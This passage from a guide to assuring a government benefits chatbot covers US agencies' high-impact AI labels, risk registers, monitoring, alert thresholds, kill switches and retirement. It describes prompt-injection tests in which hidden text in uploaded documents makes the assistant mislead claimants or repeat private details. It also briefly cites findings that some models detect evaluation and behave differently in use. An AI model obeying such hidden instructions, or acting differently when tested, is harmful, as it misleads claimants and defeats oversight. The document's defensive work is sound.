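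OPM thinks over-caution is common. In *Hey Siri hire a federal employee*, a post that accompanied Kupor's memo, OPM says others had interpreted the high-impact standard too strictly and so held back from using AI in hiring. If agencies applied the high-impact label too widely at first, most honest corrections would remove it, so the fact that most changes were removals doesn't prove evasion.

The argument that agencies evade the high-impact label rests on how they use the words "principal basis". FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services applied the label to two of nearly 450 uses, compared with 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. HHS had not even presumed high impact for a planned tool that would do the first scoring of scholarship essays. The percentages are weak evidence because the agencies do different work, but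 a first score can clearly determine which applicants get a closer look.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, says in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) that an agency can leave a tool without safeguards when the tool strongly influences an outcome but doesn't make the decision. Kupor's memo partly addresses this by requiring a high-impact label wherever officials merely ratify the AI's output, but the requirement works only if someone checks what officials actually do.

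The Department of Homeland Security provides evidence for both readings. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It published its next update in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes these changes:

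- The department raised an airport screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact, the only change in that direction.
- It downgraded a visa database tool and gave a reason, which was that officers use it as an advanced search function.
- It downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published.
- It moved a licence plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields too.
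- It retired a tool that had scored immigrants on their risk of absconding since 2019.

The deletions may be innocent, because OMB requires the safeguard fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses. But an agency that has already done an assessment has no legitimate reason to remove it from view. The change to the licence plate tool is the most doubtful of the five, because a tool that has operated for ten months is hard to describe as a pilot of limited duration.

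Outside auditors could settle more of these disputes. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration examined a pilot that flags possible fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, and the inspector general disagreed. OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact. The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory, and the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

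One audit can't show how common such errors are. On the evidence so far, reclassification looks like a proper correction at Oak Ridge, but in the fraud and licence plate cases it looks like a way to avoid the rule, or at best serious carelessness. The cases differ in whether the agency can show how staff use the output. A department that removes a label should publish an explanation of that use, keep the old assessment on file and have someone outside the project approve the change.

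The benefits assistant should also keep its high-impact label if the lookup is removed, because a claimant who gets a wrong answer about savings may still never apply. Someone may suggest dropping the label because the assistant would handle much less private data, but that would not remove this risk.

### The decision on the benefits assistant

The team has already tried to fix the problem with a filter, which cut successful attacks from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. Accepting the remaining risk with the record lookup connected would break the department's limit and endanger people in hiding. Abandoning the assistant would deny claimants a service that answers most of their questions well. The best choice is to launch the assistant without the record lookup and have a named official accept the risk that remains.

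The testers first have to test that exact version. Suppose 15 of 1,500 new documents succeed again. The criterion is still unmet, but the score, based on the upper bound, is just within the limit. Suppose the assistant also passes its test on poor scans.

The department also agreed in advance to keep uploads off if the assistant failed this criterion. The safer course would be to keep that commitment and launch a chatbot that only answers typed questions. But uploads would help the many claimants who struggle to explain an official letter in their own words. The criterion was meant to prevent the exposure of another person's details, which the assistant can no longer fetch without the lookup. These reasons would have been just as good before the test. Allowing uploads would still override a commitment, so the senior responsible owner should make the decision openly and not leave it to the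 project team.

The owner agrees to a launch on 1 February 2027, on these conditions:

- Engineers close the assistant's account on the claims database.
- The application deletes each uploaded document when the conversation ends, so that hidden text can't reach the tools caseworkers use.
- Ordinary code checks every appeal deadline against the date the claimant types in. The score takes no credit for this check, because testers haven't yet measured how much it helps.
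- The lookup stays off until the assistant meets the 0.2 per cent criterion and testers have confirmed that the lookup can't return a hidden address.

The owner signs to accept the residual risk that a hidden instruction could make the assistant mislead a claimant or repeat private details from an uploaded document. The acceptance lasts three months, until 30 April 2027. At 20 attempts a year, the department can expect about five in that time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly 7.5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent over a full year.

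The testers must run the attack test again with new documents by the end of April. Until then, the team can improve the filter and try a newer model. If the assistant fails again, the owner must make a new decision rather than extend the old one. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, uploads will be turned off that day.

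## Recording the actions taken on each risk

The owner's acceptance expires on 30 April 2027, and the people responsible for it may have changed jobs by then. Whoever takes over the benefits assistant will need to know which weakness the department found, what it did in response, and whether that helped.

### Five records and how they connect

The department needs five records, each with its own purpose and usually its own author.

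| Record | Purpose | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Lists every identified risk with its score, owner, actions and status | Project team |
| Test report | Sets out what the testers did and found | Independent reviewer |
| Action plan | Gives each repair an owner and a deadline | Project and security teams |
| Signed acceptance | Names the official who agreed to run the system with its remaining risk, the conditions and the expiry date | Senior responsible owner |
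| Public record | Explains to outsiders what the system does and how the department controls its risks | Head of the service, after a security check |

Each entry in the register links to the test report, the plan and the acceptance by reference number, so a reader who doubts a score can look up the evidence. Pasting full results into every document is a mistake, because someone will eventually update one copy and forget the others.

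The UK Government toolkit includes a workbook for recording risks, but a department may use its existing register if people can see and update the risks, mitigations and owners. This requirement is weak, because a register could meet it without containing any test results. The toolkit also encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with two central teams. If several departments had bought chatbots built on the same model, a shared log might be the first sign that they all had the same weakness.

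The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that a test report include a summary of the objectives, methods and metrics, the result of each test case, an analysis of what caused any failures, and recommendations. Each recommendation should specify whether the fix is needed before launch or can wait for a later release. The benefits assistant's report would list all 1,500 documents and explain how 15 of them succeeded. It should also give the exact version tested and account for any trials the testers discarded, which the Australian list doesn't include.

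The same guidance advises agencies to record which experts they consulted, what those experts recommended and how the advice changed the system. This record matters most when the department didn't follow the advice. If domestic abuse specialists had objected to the record lookup and the department had connected it anyway, their objection should be on file.

American agencies record how they will fix security weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones, which lists each known weakness, the work and resources needed to correct it, and the deadline for each step. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) found that state agencies' plans for fixing cyber security shortfalls ran from a few months to four years. It recommends regular progress reports to senior managers or an audit committee. The benefits assistant has a stronger safeguard against delay,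 because uploads will be turned off on 30 April if nobody has repeated the attack test, and the team would find the loss of a feature harder to ignore than a progress report.

### Planned, done and shown to work

A register can make a system look safer than it is if it records a planned fix as a completed one. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, separates two checks that teams often merge: whether the team made the improvement, and whether the improvement solved the problem. Engineers could install the upload filter perfectly and still find that instructions inside a picture get past it.

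The register therefore needs three statuses for actions:

- **Planned** means that a named person has agreed to do the work by a certain date. The risk is the same as before.
- **Done** means that the change is in the running system. A release record or a copy of the settings is enough evidence.
- **Shown to work** means that someone tested the changed system and measured the effect.

Only an action with the last status should lower the risk score, whether the action relies on people or software. Suppose the department sets up a team to catch wrong answers about appeals. The action is done once the staff are hired, but the department learns whether it works only by planting, say, 20 wrong answers and counting how many the team finds.

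### A full register entry

A usable entry records the risk, the criterion, the result, the system version, the score before and after action, the remaining risk, and the review date. It also lists each action with its owner, due date and evidence of completion. The example below shows what the benefits assistant's entry for hidden instructions in uploads might look like on launch day. The reference numbers and some of the dates are invented.

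| Field | Entry BA-07, updated 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Risk | Hidden instructions in an uploaded document make the assistant mislead a claimant, who could miss an appeal, or repeat private details from the document |
| Criterion | At most 0.2% of attacks succeed, shown by 1,500 attacks with no successes |
| Result | Not met. 15 of 1,500 new documents succeeded (1%, upper bound 1.54%). Test report TR-3, 20 January 2027 |
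| System version | Release 1.3: supplier's model fixed at its December version, instructions version 14, upload filter version 2, uploads on, record lookup off |
| Score before action | 16 (likelihood 4, impact 4). Test report TR-1, release 1.1, lookup on |
| Score after action | 6 (likelihood 3, impact 2), against a limit of 6 |
| Remaining risk | At 20 attempts a year, a 27% yearly chance of at least one successful attack, or 7.5% by 30 April. The senior responsible owner signed acceptance RA-2 on 29 January |
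| Review date | 30 April 2027, or earlier if anything listed under "System version" changes |

The actions need a table of their own, because each has a different owner and has reached a different stage.

| Action | Owner | Due date | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out text that people can't see | Head of software | 11 December 2026 | Shown to work | Successes fell from 60 to 15 in 1,500 (TR-1 and TR-2) |
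| Close the assistant's account on the claims database | Manager of the claims database | 29 January 2027 | Shown to work | Testers tried the old login and the database refused it |
| Delete each upload when the conversation ends | Head of software | 29 January 2027 | Shown to work | Testers uploaded 50 marked documents and found no copies in the department's storage |
| Check appeal deadlines with ordinary code | Head of appeals | 29 January 2027 | Done | Release record only. Testers will measure the effect by 31 March, and the score takes no credit until then |
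| Improve the filter | Head of software | 31 March 2027 | Planned | None yet |
| Repeat the attack test with new documents | Head of security | 30 April 2027 | Planned | None yet. Without a test by this date, uploads go off |

The entry includes the assumption of 20 attempts a year so that others can challenge it. If the security team logged 45 or more attempts a year, the yearly chance of a successful attack would pass 50 per cent and the score would rise to 8, over the limit.

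### A poor version of the same entry

A hurried project manager might describe the same situation like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Prompt injection |
| Criterion | System must be secure |
| Result | Tested, minor issues found |
| System version | Latest |
| Score before and after | 16, now 4 |
| Action | Filter added, outputs monitored |
| Owner | Project team |
| Due date | Ongoing |
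| Evidence of completion | Supplier has confirmed |
| Remaining risk | Low |
| Review date | To be confirmed |

The entry's most dangerous fault is that it leaves out the record lookup. The risk scores low only while the lookup is off, and turning it back on would raise the score to 12. A manager who wanted to restore the lookup would see a risk marked "low" and no reason to ask for another test.

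The score of 4 is also wrong because it ignores the upper bound, which gives a score of 6. The entry uses "minor issues" to describe a success rate five times the permitted maximum, and readers cannot tell because the entry gives neither the limit nor the result.

The other faults make it hard to hold anyone to account. An action marked "ongoing" can never be late, and a project team may disband after launch. The supplier's confirmation shows only what the supplier believes. "Prompt injection" names a technique, not its consequence, so a benefits manager could read it without realising that someone might lose an appeal.

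The full entry might take an afternoon to write, compared with two minutes for the poor one. A department with 60 risks on its register can't spend an afternoon on each, so it should write full entries only for risks with a failed or untested criterion or a score near the limit.

### Audit trails, change logs and written reasons

A register entry describes the system on one date. An investigator needs logs to find out how the system reached that state or why it started to misbehave. ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers to keep an audit trail of the operation and management of the system's models, datasets and prompts. Operators must log system and user actions, partly to help them investigate incidents.

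Keeping a log of changes to the system's instructions and other settings is only a recommendation, which seems too weak because one altered sentence in the benefits assistant's instructions could affect every answer it gives. The department writes those instructions, so it can easily keep the log itself, recording the old and new wording, who made the change and why, and which tests followed. If complaints about wrong deadlines began on 9 March and the log showed an edit on 8 March, staff would know to check that edit first.

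Logging can conflict with other controls. The assistant deletes every upload when the conversation ends, so an investigator who learns of an attack a week later won't have the document. The department could keep the text that the filter removed, the assistant's reply and a digital fingerprint of each file in a restricted store that caseworkers' tools can't read. The store would also hold private information, so it would need an owner and a deletion date.

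ETSI has a stricter rule for operators that use a model or component without good documentation or security. They must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier offered the component. They must also assess the risk, apply controls to reduce it, and share the documentation with users in an accessible form. If the assistant's supplier refused to describe its training data, the department's note should list the other suppliers it approached and what each one offered, because an auditor would find it hard to check a bare statement that no alternative was available.

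### When an assurance case is worth writing

A register lists risks separately, which can hide how they depend on each other. An assurance case considers them together. Kapusta and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. Their top-level claim is that the system, while it operates within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Whoever writes the case divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support or refute it.

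The benefits department might start from the claim that accepting uploads until 30 April poses no unacceptable risk to claimants. The claim depends on four others:

- The assistant can't reach claim records. The evidence is the refused login.
- Hidden text can't reach the tools that caseworkers use. The evidence is the test with 50 marked documents.
- Hidden instructions rarely succeed. The evidence is the attack test, combined with the assumption of 20 attempts a year.
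- Staff would notice a successful attack and switch uploads off quickly. The department has timed a shutdown, but nobody has tested whether staff would notice.

Laying the argument out this way makes two gaps obvious. The figure of 20 attempts is a guess, and half of the last claim has no evidence. In a risk register, the same gaps could be recorded in separate entries with different owners, which would make them harder to notice.

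Kapusta and colleagues describe how specialist teams can each approve a system and miss a weakness that none of their checks cover. In their example, security testers check a robot's software for familiar faults and a safety board checks its mechanical parts, but neither considers whether a manipulated input could make the robot move dangerously. Their framework reuses the evidence that such teams already produce, so building an assurance case need not involve repeating the tests.

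An assurance case takes skilled people's time, but it is worth the effort when the possible harm is severe and the argument relies on several teams' evidence or on controls that depend on each other. A chatbot that gives out library opening hours doesn't need one. A single page would probably be enough for the assistant without its lookup. The department should write a full case before anyone reconnects the lookup, because a mistake could reveal where someone is hiding.

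The usual objection to an assurance case is that it invites one-sided argument. Its author sets out to show that the system is acceptable, and will tend to collect evidence that supports this and overlook the rest. Readers who follow a tidy chain of claims may not ask what is missing, and so may find the case more convincing than they should. A department could truthfully cite the refused login and the deleted documents without mentioning that testers had extracted a landlord's bank details on the second day.

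Defenders of the method reply that it makes bias easier to find, provided someone independent tries to refute the argument. The author should list the evidence for and against each claim, and state in advance what result would prove it wrong. This is a good answer if the reviewer is independent, but the Department of Defense framework does not require that. It has the system's developers set the rules for reviewing and accepting the case and prescribes no particular roles, so a developer could follow it and still choose a sympathetic reviewer. The benefits department should let someone outside the project pick the reviewer, and should put the failed criterion on the first page.

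### What auditors have found

Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines in New South Wales, uses a model to estimate which people are vulnerable, so that staff can take them out of the queue for garnishee orders, which recover debts from wages or bank accounts. According to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Revenue NSW’s administration of hardship assistance* (2025), the model's accuracy fell from 97 per cent in July 2021 to 83 per cent in April 2025. Revenue NSW tested the model regularly but had never documented how accurate it needed to be, so the auditors found no evidence on whether 83 per cent met the agency's expectations.

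Revenue NSW's risk records also had gaps. Some assessments lacked complete risk ratings or details of controls. The agency had not revisited its 2023 assessment of the garnishee system or added the findings to its main risk documents. However, senior managers had reviewed and accepted key risks, and the model doesn't decide on its own whether enforcement goes ahead. The auditors recommended that by October 2026 every tool should have a current risk assessment and documented expectations for accuracy. Documenting those expectations takes very little work. With one line written in 2021, such as "review the model if accuracy falls below 90 per cent", staff would have known when to act.

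New South Wales's 2026 audit looked at AI in ten agencies. All ten had an AI register, but four listed only systems that had been through the state's AI assessment. Those registers left out unassessed systems, which a full list might have prompted someone to assess. Of 15 projects the auditors examined, four had no cyber risk assessment. On cyber security more generally, the Audit Office of New South Wales found that four agencies couldn't fully support the ratings they had given themselves. Two admitted checking the evidence only for requirements they had marked as compliant.

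The Australian National Audit Office found similar problems in a 2025 audit of Australia's tax office. Of the AI models in use, 74 per cent had no completed data ethics assessment, although the tax office's own framework required one. The tax office had put 14 models into service between July 2023 and May 2024, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone was monitoring their performance. Ethics assessments cover more than security, so the 74 per cent is better evidence of poor record-keeping than of insecure models.

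Governments can also approve vendors before receiving all the evidence about their systems' risks. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the purchase of AI scribes, which write up medical notes for doctors. Five of the 20 approved vendors had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the tender required, and eleven had not supplied an outside audit report or security certificate. The province had also not set roles or timelines for tracking AI projects after they were endorsed.

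These findings don't prove that a missing record harmed anyone, and some of the undocumented work may have been done. But without the record, a public body can't show that it did the work, and its own managers can't check. In Britain, the National Audit Office (2026) advises audit and risk committees to consider whether an organisation is clear about the risks it must manage when it uses AI. A committee could check this quickly by picking one action marked "done" and asking to see the evidence the same day.

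### What to publish and what to keep back

British departments publish records of their algorithmic tools in a standard format. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* record, updated in May 2026, covers a tool that drafts fraud risk assessments for trained staff to correct. The record names the supplier, Deloitte, and the model, GPT-5.2, and lists the cloud services, the login system and the steps that process each upload. The performance section describes reviews by fraud experts but gives no results. The record also lists four risks and describes each mitigation in a sentence or two, but gives no scores, owners or dates.

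This balance is arguably the wrong way round for security. An attacker could make some use of the technical details, although only authorised staff can access the tool, but the public can't find out how often its drafts are wrong. The record also shows why versions and review dates matter. A senior official approved the tool's privacy assessment in March 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and the record mentions no later assessment. The 2025 assessment considered generative AI in general and may still hold, but readers can't tell whether it does.

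American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and every agency fills in the same fields for each use. This makes gaps easier to spot, such as NASA's unfinished independent review, but the entries can be unreliable. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. Australia has a similar problem. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes research that found many Australian agencies are not properly meeting their AI transparency duties.

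Security teams have a reasonable argument against publishing more. A full account of the 15 successful documents would show people how to attack the assistant, and the department has no complete fix. Even an overall success rate might encourage someone to try. But a determined attacker can upload documents to a public chatbot until one works, while a claimant has no practical way to test it. Complete secrecy would therefore hide the weakness from claimants more effectively than from attackers, and would also spare the department some embarrassment.

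ETSI partly favours openness. When developers can't resolve a security threat, they must tell the operator, who must tell users. The standard recommends that the notice describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. Developers and operators must also publish a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities, which would give a researcher who found a new attack on the assistant a safe way to report it.

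A workable test is whether a detail would help a claimant more than an attacker.

| Information about the assistant | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion, result and number of attacks | Yes | Outsiders can judge the department's standard and compare it with others |
| Accepted risk, the official's post and the expiry date | Yes | Someone is publicly answerable, and people can ask what happened on 30 April |
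| Model and release tested | Yes | The result means little without them |
| Text and techniques of the 15 successful documents | No | Attackers could copy them, so they should go only to the supplier, auditors and other departments |
| Filter rules and alert settings | No | Attackers could design documents to avoid them |

Each decision to withhold information should have an owner and a review date, like any other entry in the register. Otherwise a detail could stay secret for years after engineers have fixed the fault that made it sensitive.

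Claimants need a notice much shorter than a register entry, shown when they upload a document. It could read: "Hidden text in a document can make this assistant give a wrong answer. This happened with 15 of the 1,500 documents we used to test it. Always check an appeal deadline against the date on your decision letter."

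## Checking that the judgement still holds after launch

The notice that claimants see describes a test from January 2027. It stays accurate only while the benefits assistant, its users and the attacks on it resemble those in the test. The supplier could replace the model, staff could edit the instructions or guidance, a new law could bring in different claimants, and engineers could connect another tool. Attackers can also improve their methods even if the assistant doesn't change.

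Organisations were already using Microsoft 365 Copilot when researchers found EchoLeak, a 2025 email attack on it, so a customer could have tested the product carefully and still missed the attack. NCSC-IE also describes a January 2025 flaw in Langflow, a software package for building AI systems. The flaw exposed thousands of installations across several industries, and a department could have been exposed without changing anything, because its supplier used the package.

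Reliability can decline too, as it did with Revenue NSW's model for finding vulnerable people. None of the real security incidents in NCSC-IE's risk assessment happened in a government system. This is only mildly reassuring, because few Irish public bodies have the monitoring that would reveal an incident.

### Events that reopen the decision

American agencies must plan how they will reassess a high-impact system after a "significant modification". The Office of Management and Budget defines the term as an update to the AI, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". A significant change in scope or purpose also counts.

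The definition is sensible but partly circular, since an agency often can't tell whether an update has made an old test misleading until it runs a new one. It also covers only updates, though a newly published attack can make a test result misleading without any update.

In EN 304 223, ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing. ETSI doesn't define "major", and the recommendation doesn't apply to operators. ETSI does require both developers and operators to address any security risks that arise when someone adds or changes a setting.

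The department can avoid most arguments about "significant" and "major" by listing the events before launch.

| Event | Significant modification under M-25-21? | What the department does |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its filters | Yes, if the assistant's impact changes meaningfully | Repeats the attack and deadline tests |
| Staff edit the assistant's instructions | Depends on the edit | Runs a short test, then the full one if results get worse |
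| Engineers connect the record lookup or another tool | Almost certainly | Treats it as a new launch |
| A new law brings in different claimants | Probably, as a change of context | Tests the new kinds of question and document |
| Researchers publish a new attack | Probably not | Tries the attack on the assistant within days |
| An alert or incident suggests the accepted risk has grown | Not by itself | Investigates and asks the owner for a new decision |

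The department can follow this list only if it hears about changes in time. ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model, and recommends that developers give operators early access to new versions. The department should write notice and early access into the supplier's contract.

### What to log and watch

For each conversation, the department should log the time, the question, the reply, the guidance pages used, and the versions of the model, instructions and filter. The department also needs the file fingerprints and filtered text from the restricted store. ETSI only recommends that operators analyse the logs they must keep, so a department could meet the requirement without anyone reading them.

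*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It reports practitioners' views and published findings, so it is a better guide to what people find difficult than to how often monitoring fails. One difficulty is that logs are often scattered across several systems. For example, the department holds the assistant's chat logs, while the supplier holds the model's logs. An investigator can match the two sets of logs if both use the same reference number for each conversation.

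The department also lacks correct answers to compare with live outputs. For appeal deadlines, it can use its existing check, which is done with ordinary code. Claimants' typing mistakes will cause some disagreements between the check and the system, but a sudden increase would need explaining.

The UK Government toolkit recommends alerts that trigger when live performance differs from pre-launch results. The department can therefore base several alerts on its acceptance criteria. The figures below are illustrative.

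| Measure | Alert | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Successful test attacks | 8 or more out of 300 in a month | Head of security |
| Deadlines that disagree with ordinary code | More than 1% in a week | Head of appeals |
| Letters the assistant can't read | More than 10% in a week | Head of software |
| Uploads with hidden text | Twice the usual weekly number | Head of security |
| The 50 fixed questions asked every morning | A sudden shift in the answers | Head of software |

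A participant in one of the workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. The department should give each responder a deputy and let either switch off uploads without waiting for the senior responsible owner. A false alarm would inconvenience claimants for a day or so, while a delay during a real attack could cause someone to lose an appeal.

### Setting the alert for test attacks

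The owner accepted an attack success rate of about 1 per cent, so a monthly test with 300 documents should produce about three successes. The number will vary by chance. If each attack succeeds independently with a 1 per cent chance, the probability of eight or more successes is:

1 − Σ C(300, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(300 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 7, ≈ 0.011

An alert set at eight successes would therefore go off by chance in about 1 per cent of months. If the true rate rose to 4 per cent, the test would produce 12 successes on average and the alert would go off in about 91 per cent of months.

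| Alert at | False alarm at 1% | Catches a rise to 2% | Catches a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 18% | 72% | 99% |
| 6 or more | 8% | 56% | 98% |
| 8 or more | 1% | 25% | 91% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 8% | 76% |

Setting the alert at six would catch a few more rises to 4 per cent, but would cause about one false alarm a year instead of one every seven years or so. Staff who get frequent false alarms may start to ignore alerts.

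An alert at eight would miss a rise to 2 per cent in three months out of four. The department can tolerate this more easily than a missed rise to 4 per cent. At a 2 per cent rate, the yearly chance of a successful attack would be 33 per cent, and the risk score would stay at 6. A 4 per cent rate would raise the score to 8, which is over the limit. It would also match the rate before engineers added the filter, which could mean the filter had stopped working.

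A two-step rule would catch more of the smaller rises. The security team tests another 300 documents within a week if there are six or seven successes, and switches uploads off the same day if there are eight or more. If the rate is still 1 per cent, the team will need the extra test about once every 14 months.

The 1 per cent false alarm rate is somewhat optimistic. The January test did not rule out a true rate as high as 1.54 per cent, and at that rate the alert would go off nearly one month in ten. Documents that share a template would also make the results vary more than the formula assumes.

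The monthly documents should be new but use the same mix of techniques as the January test. Otherwise a change in the score might only mean that the testers chose harder or easier attacks. Testers should try newly published techniques in a separate batch and act on any that works repeatedly, even if the monthly score looks normal.

Testing monthly is a judgement, since Rao and colleagues list the right frequency as an open question. Monthly tests are reasonable for an acceptance that lasts only three months, provided that the listed events also trigger tests. They don't replace the full test due by the end of April, because 300 documents are too few to show whether the assistant meets its criterion.

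### What monitoring misses

Without test attacks, the department would learn very little from three months with no successful attacks, because it expects only about five real attempts in that time. Even if the success rate had quadrupled to 4 per cent, there would be an 82 per cent chance that all five failed.

A successful attack can also leave normal-looking logs. Suppose hidden text makes the assistant wrongly say that a claimant's savings are too high. The log shows an upload, a question about savings and a reply, much like thousands of other conversations. If the filter missed the text, staff have no copy to examine. They can check a random sample of answers against the guidance for such errors, but a sample of 200 conversations a month is very unlikely to include one bad answer among 300,000.

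The claimant may also never complain, especially if the wrong answer discouraged them from applying. Workshop participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they're unhappy. A short follow-up call to a random sample of claimants would probably reveal more, though it would cost more.

Some harms are visible only across many cases. If the assistant sent Polish speakers to an adviser slightly too often, each referral could look reasonable. Staff would have to compare referral rates across languages to see the pattern. Such comparisons require more personal data, and Rao and colleagues note that monitoring can itself infringe privacy. The department could keep the totals for each language and delete the names.

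The tests may also miss problems. Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and these models may behave differently in use. Test documents should therefore look like real tenancy agreements and payslips and arrive through the public website.

### Switching off while the service continues

American agencies must, where practicable, give high-impact AI a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. The UK Government toolkit suggests procedures to bypass or deactivate a system, with backups that keep the service running. It also suggests regularly reviewing the thresholds for using them.

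The benefits assistant needs more than one switch:

- Uploads off: the assistant still answers typed questions.
- Assistant off: the website shows the ordinary guidance pages and the telephone number.
- Supplier disconnected: the department also cancels the keys that connect its systems to the model, in case an attacker has control of the service.

It is usually best to switch off only as much of the system as is needed to remove the danger, because claimants still need answers. If the assistant handled 10,000 questions a day and a fifth of those people telephoned instead, the department would get 2,000 extra calls a day. At six minutes each, those calls would need about 27 full-time advisers. Few departments have that many spare advisers, so the plan should give priority to callers with an appeal deadline that week.

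In NCSC-IE's example of a public chatbot, the department configures and tests separate kill switches for the public and internal versions. The benefits department should also test its switches in the live service, at a quiet hour, because an update may break a switch that worked before.

### Responding and restoring

Suppose 11 of 300 attack attempts succeed in the March test. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, a result this high would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 months. The head of security switches off uploads and preserves the logs before anyone changes the system. The team then checks the change log, asks the supplier whether it has altered anything, and searches recent conversations for signs of the same attacks.

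ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering from them. NCSC-IE advises public bodies to check that their plan matches the supplier's and to identify in advance which regulators they may have to notify. Staff who wait until an incident to look up a reporting deadline may miss it.

If an update caused the problem, the team can roll back to a known good state, meaning a complete, tested earlier configuration. For the assistant, that is release 1.3, exactly as the risk register describes it. Restoring only the old instructions would create an untested combination. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that operators be able to restore a known good state, which seems too weak for a public service. The department can't return to a model that its supplier has withdrawn, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the previous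 version available until the new one has passed its tests.

Rolling back won't help against a new attack that also works on the old version. In that case, uploads have to stay off until engineers find a defence and testers measure how well it works. If someone has altered the guidance store, staff should restore a copy from before the first false edit, then put back any genuine changes made since.

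Restoring the system does not help claimants who have already acted on a wrong answer. The department should find them from the logs, correct the advice, and accept late appeals where the law allows. It should then add the attack to future tests, and the owner should decide again whether to accept the risk.

### Retiring the assistant

Retiring a system requires a plan because an unused system can still hold private data and working passwords. ETSI requires operators to involve the people responsible for the data and to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. NCSC-IE adds that a public body should cancel every password, access key and service account, and record what it deleted, when, and who did it.

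For the benefits assistant, the job covers the conversation logs, the restricted store of suspicious text, the instructions and the searchable copy of the guidance. The supplier must delete its own copies and confirm in writing that it has done so. Staff should also check that the old account on the claims database is still closed.

Deleting everything at once could hurt claimants, though. Someone who missed a deadline because of the assistant may need the conversation to support a late appeal. The department should move those records to a restricted archive, keep them until the time for such appeals has passed, and then delete them. Before the service closes, it should tell claimants how to get a copy and where to take their questions.
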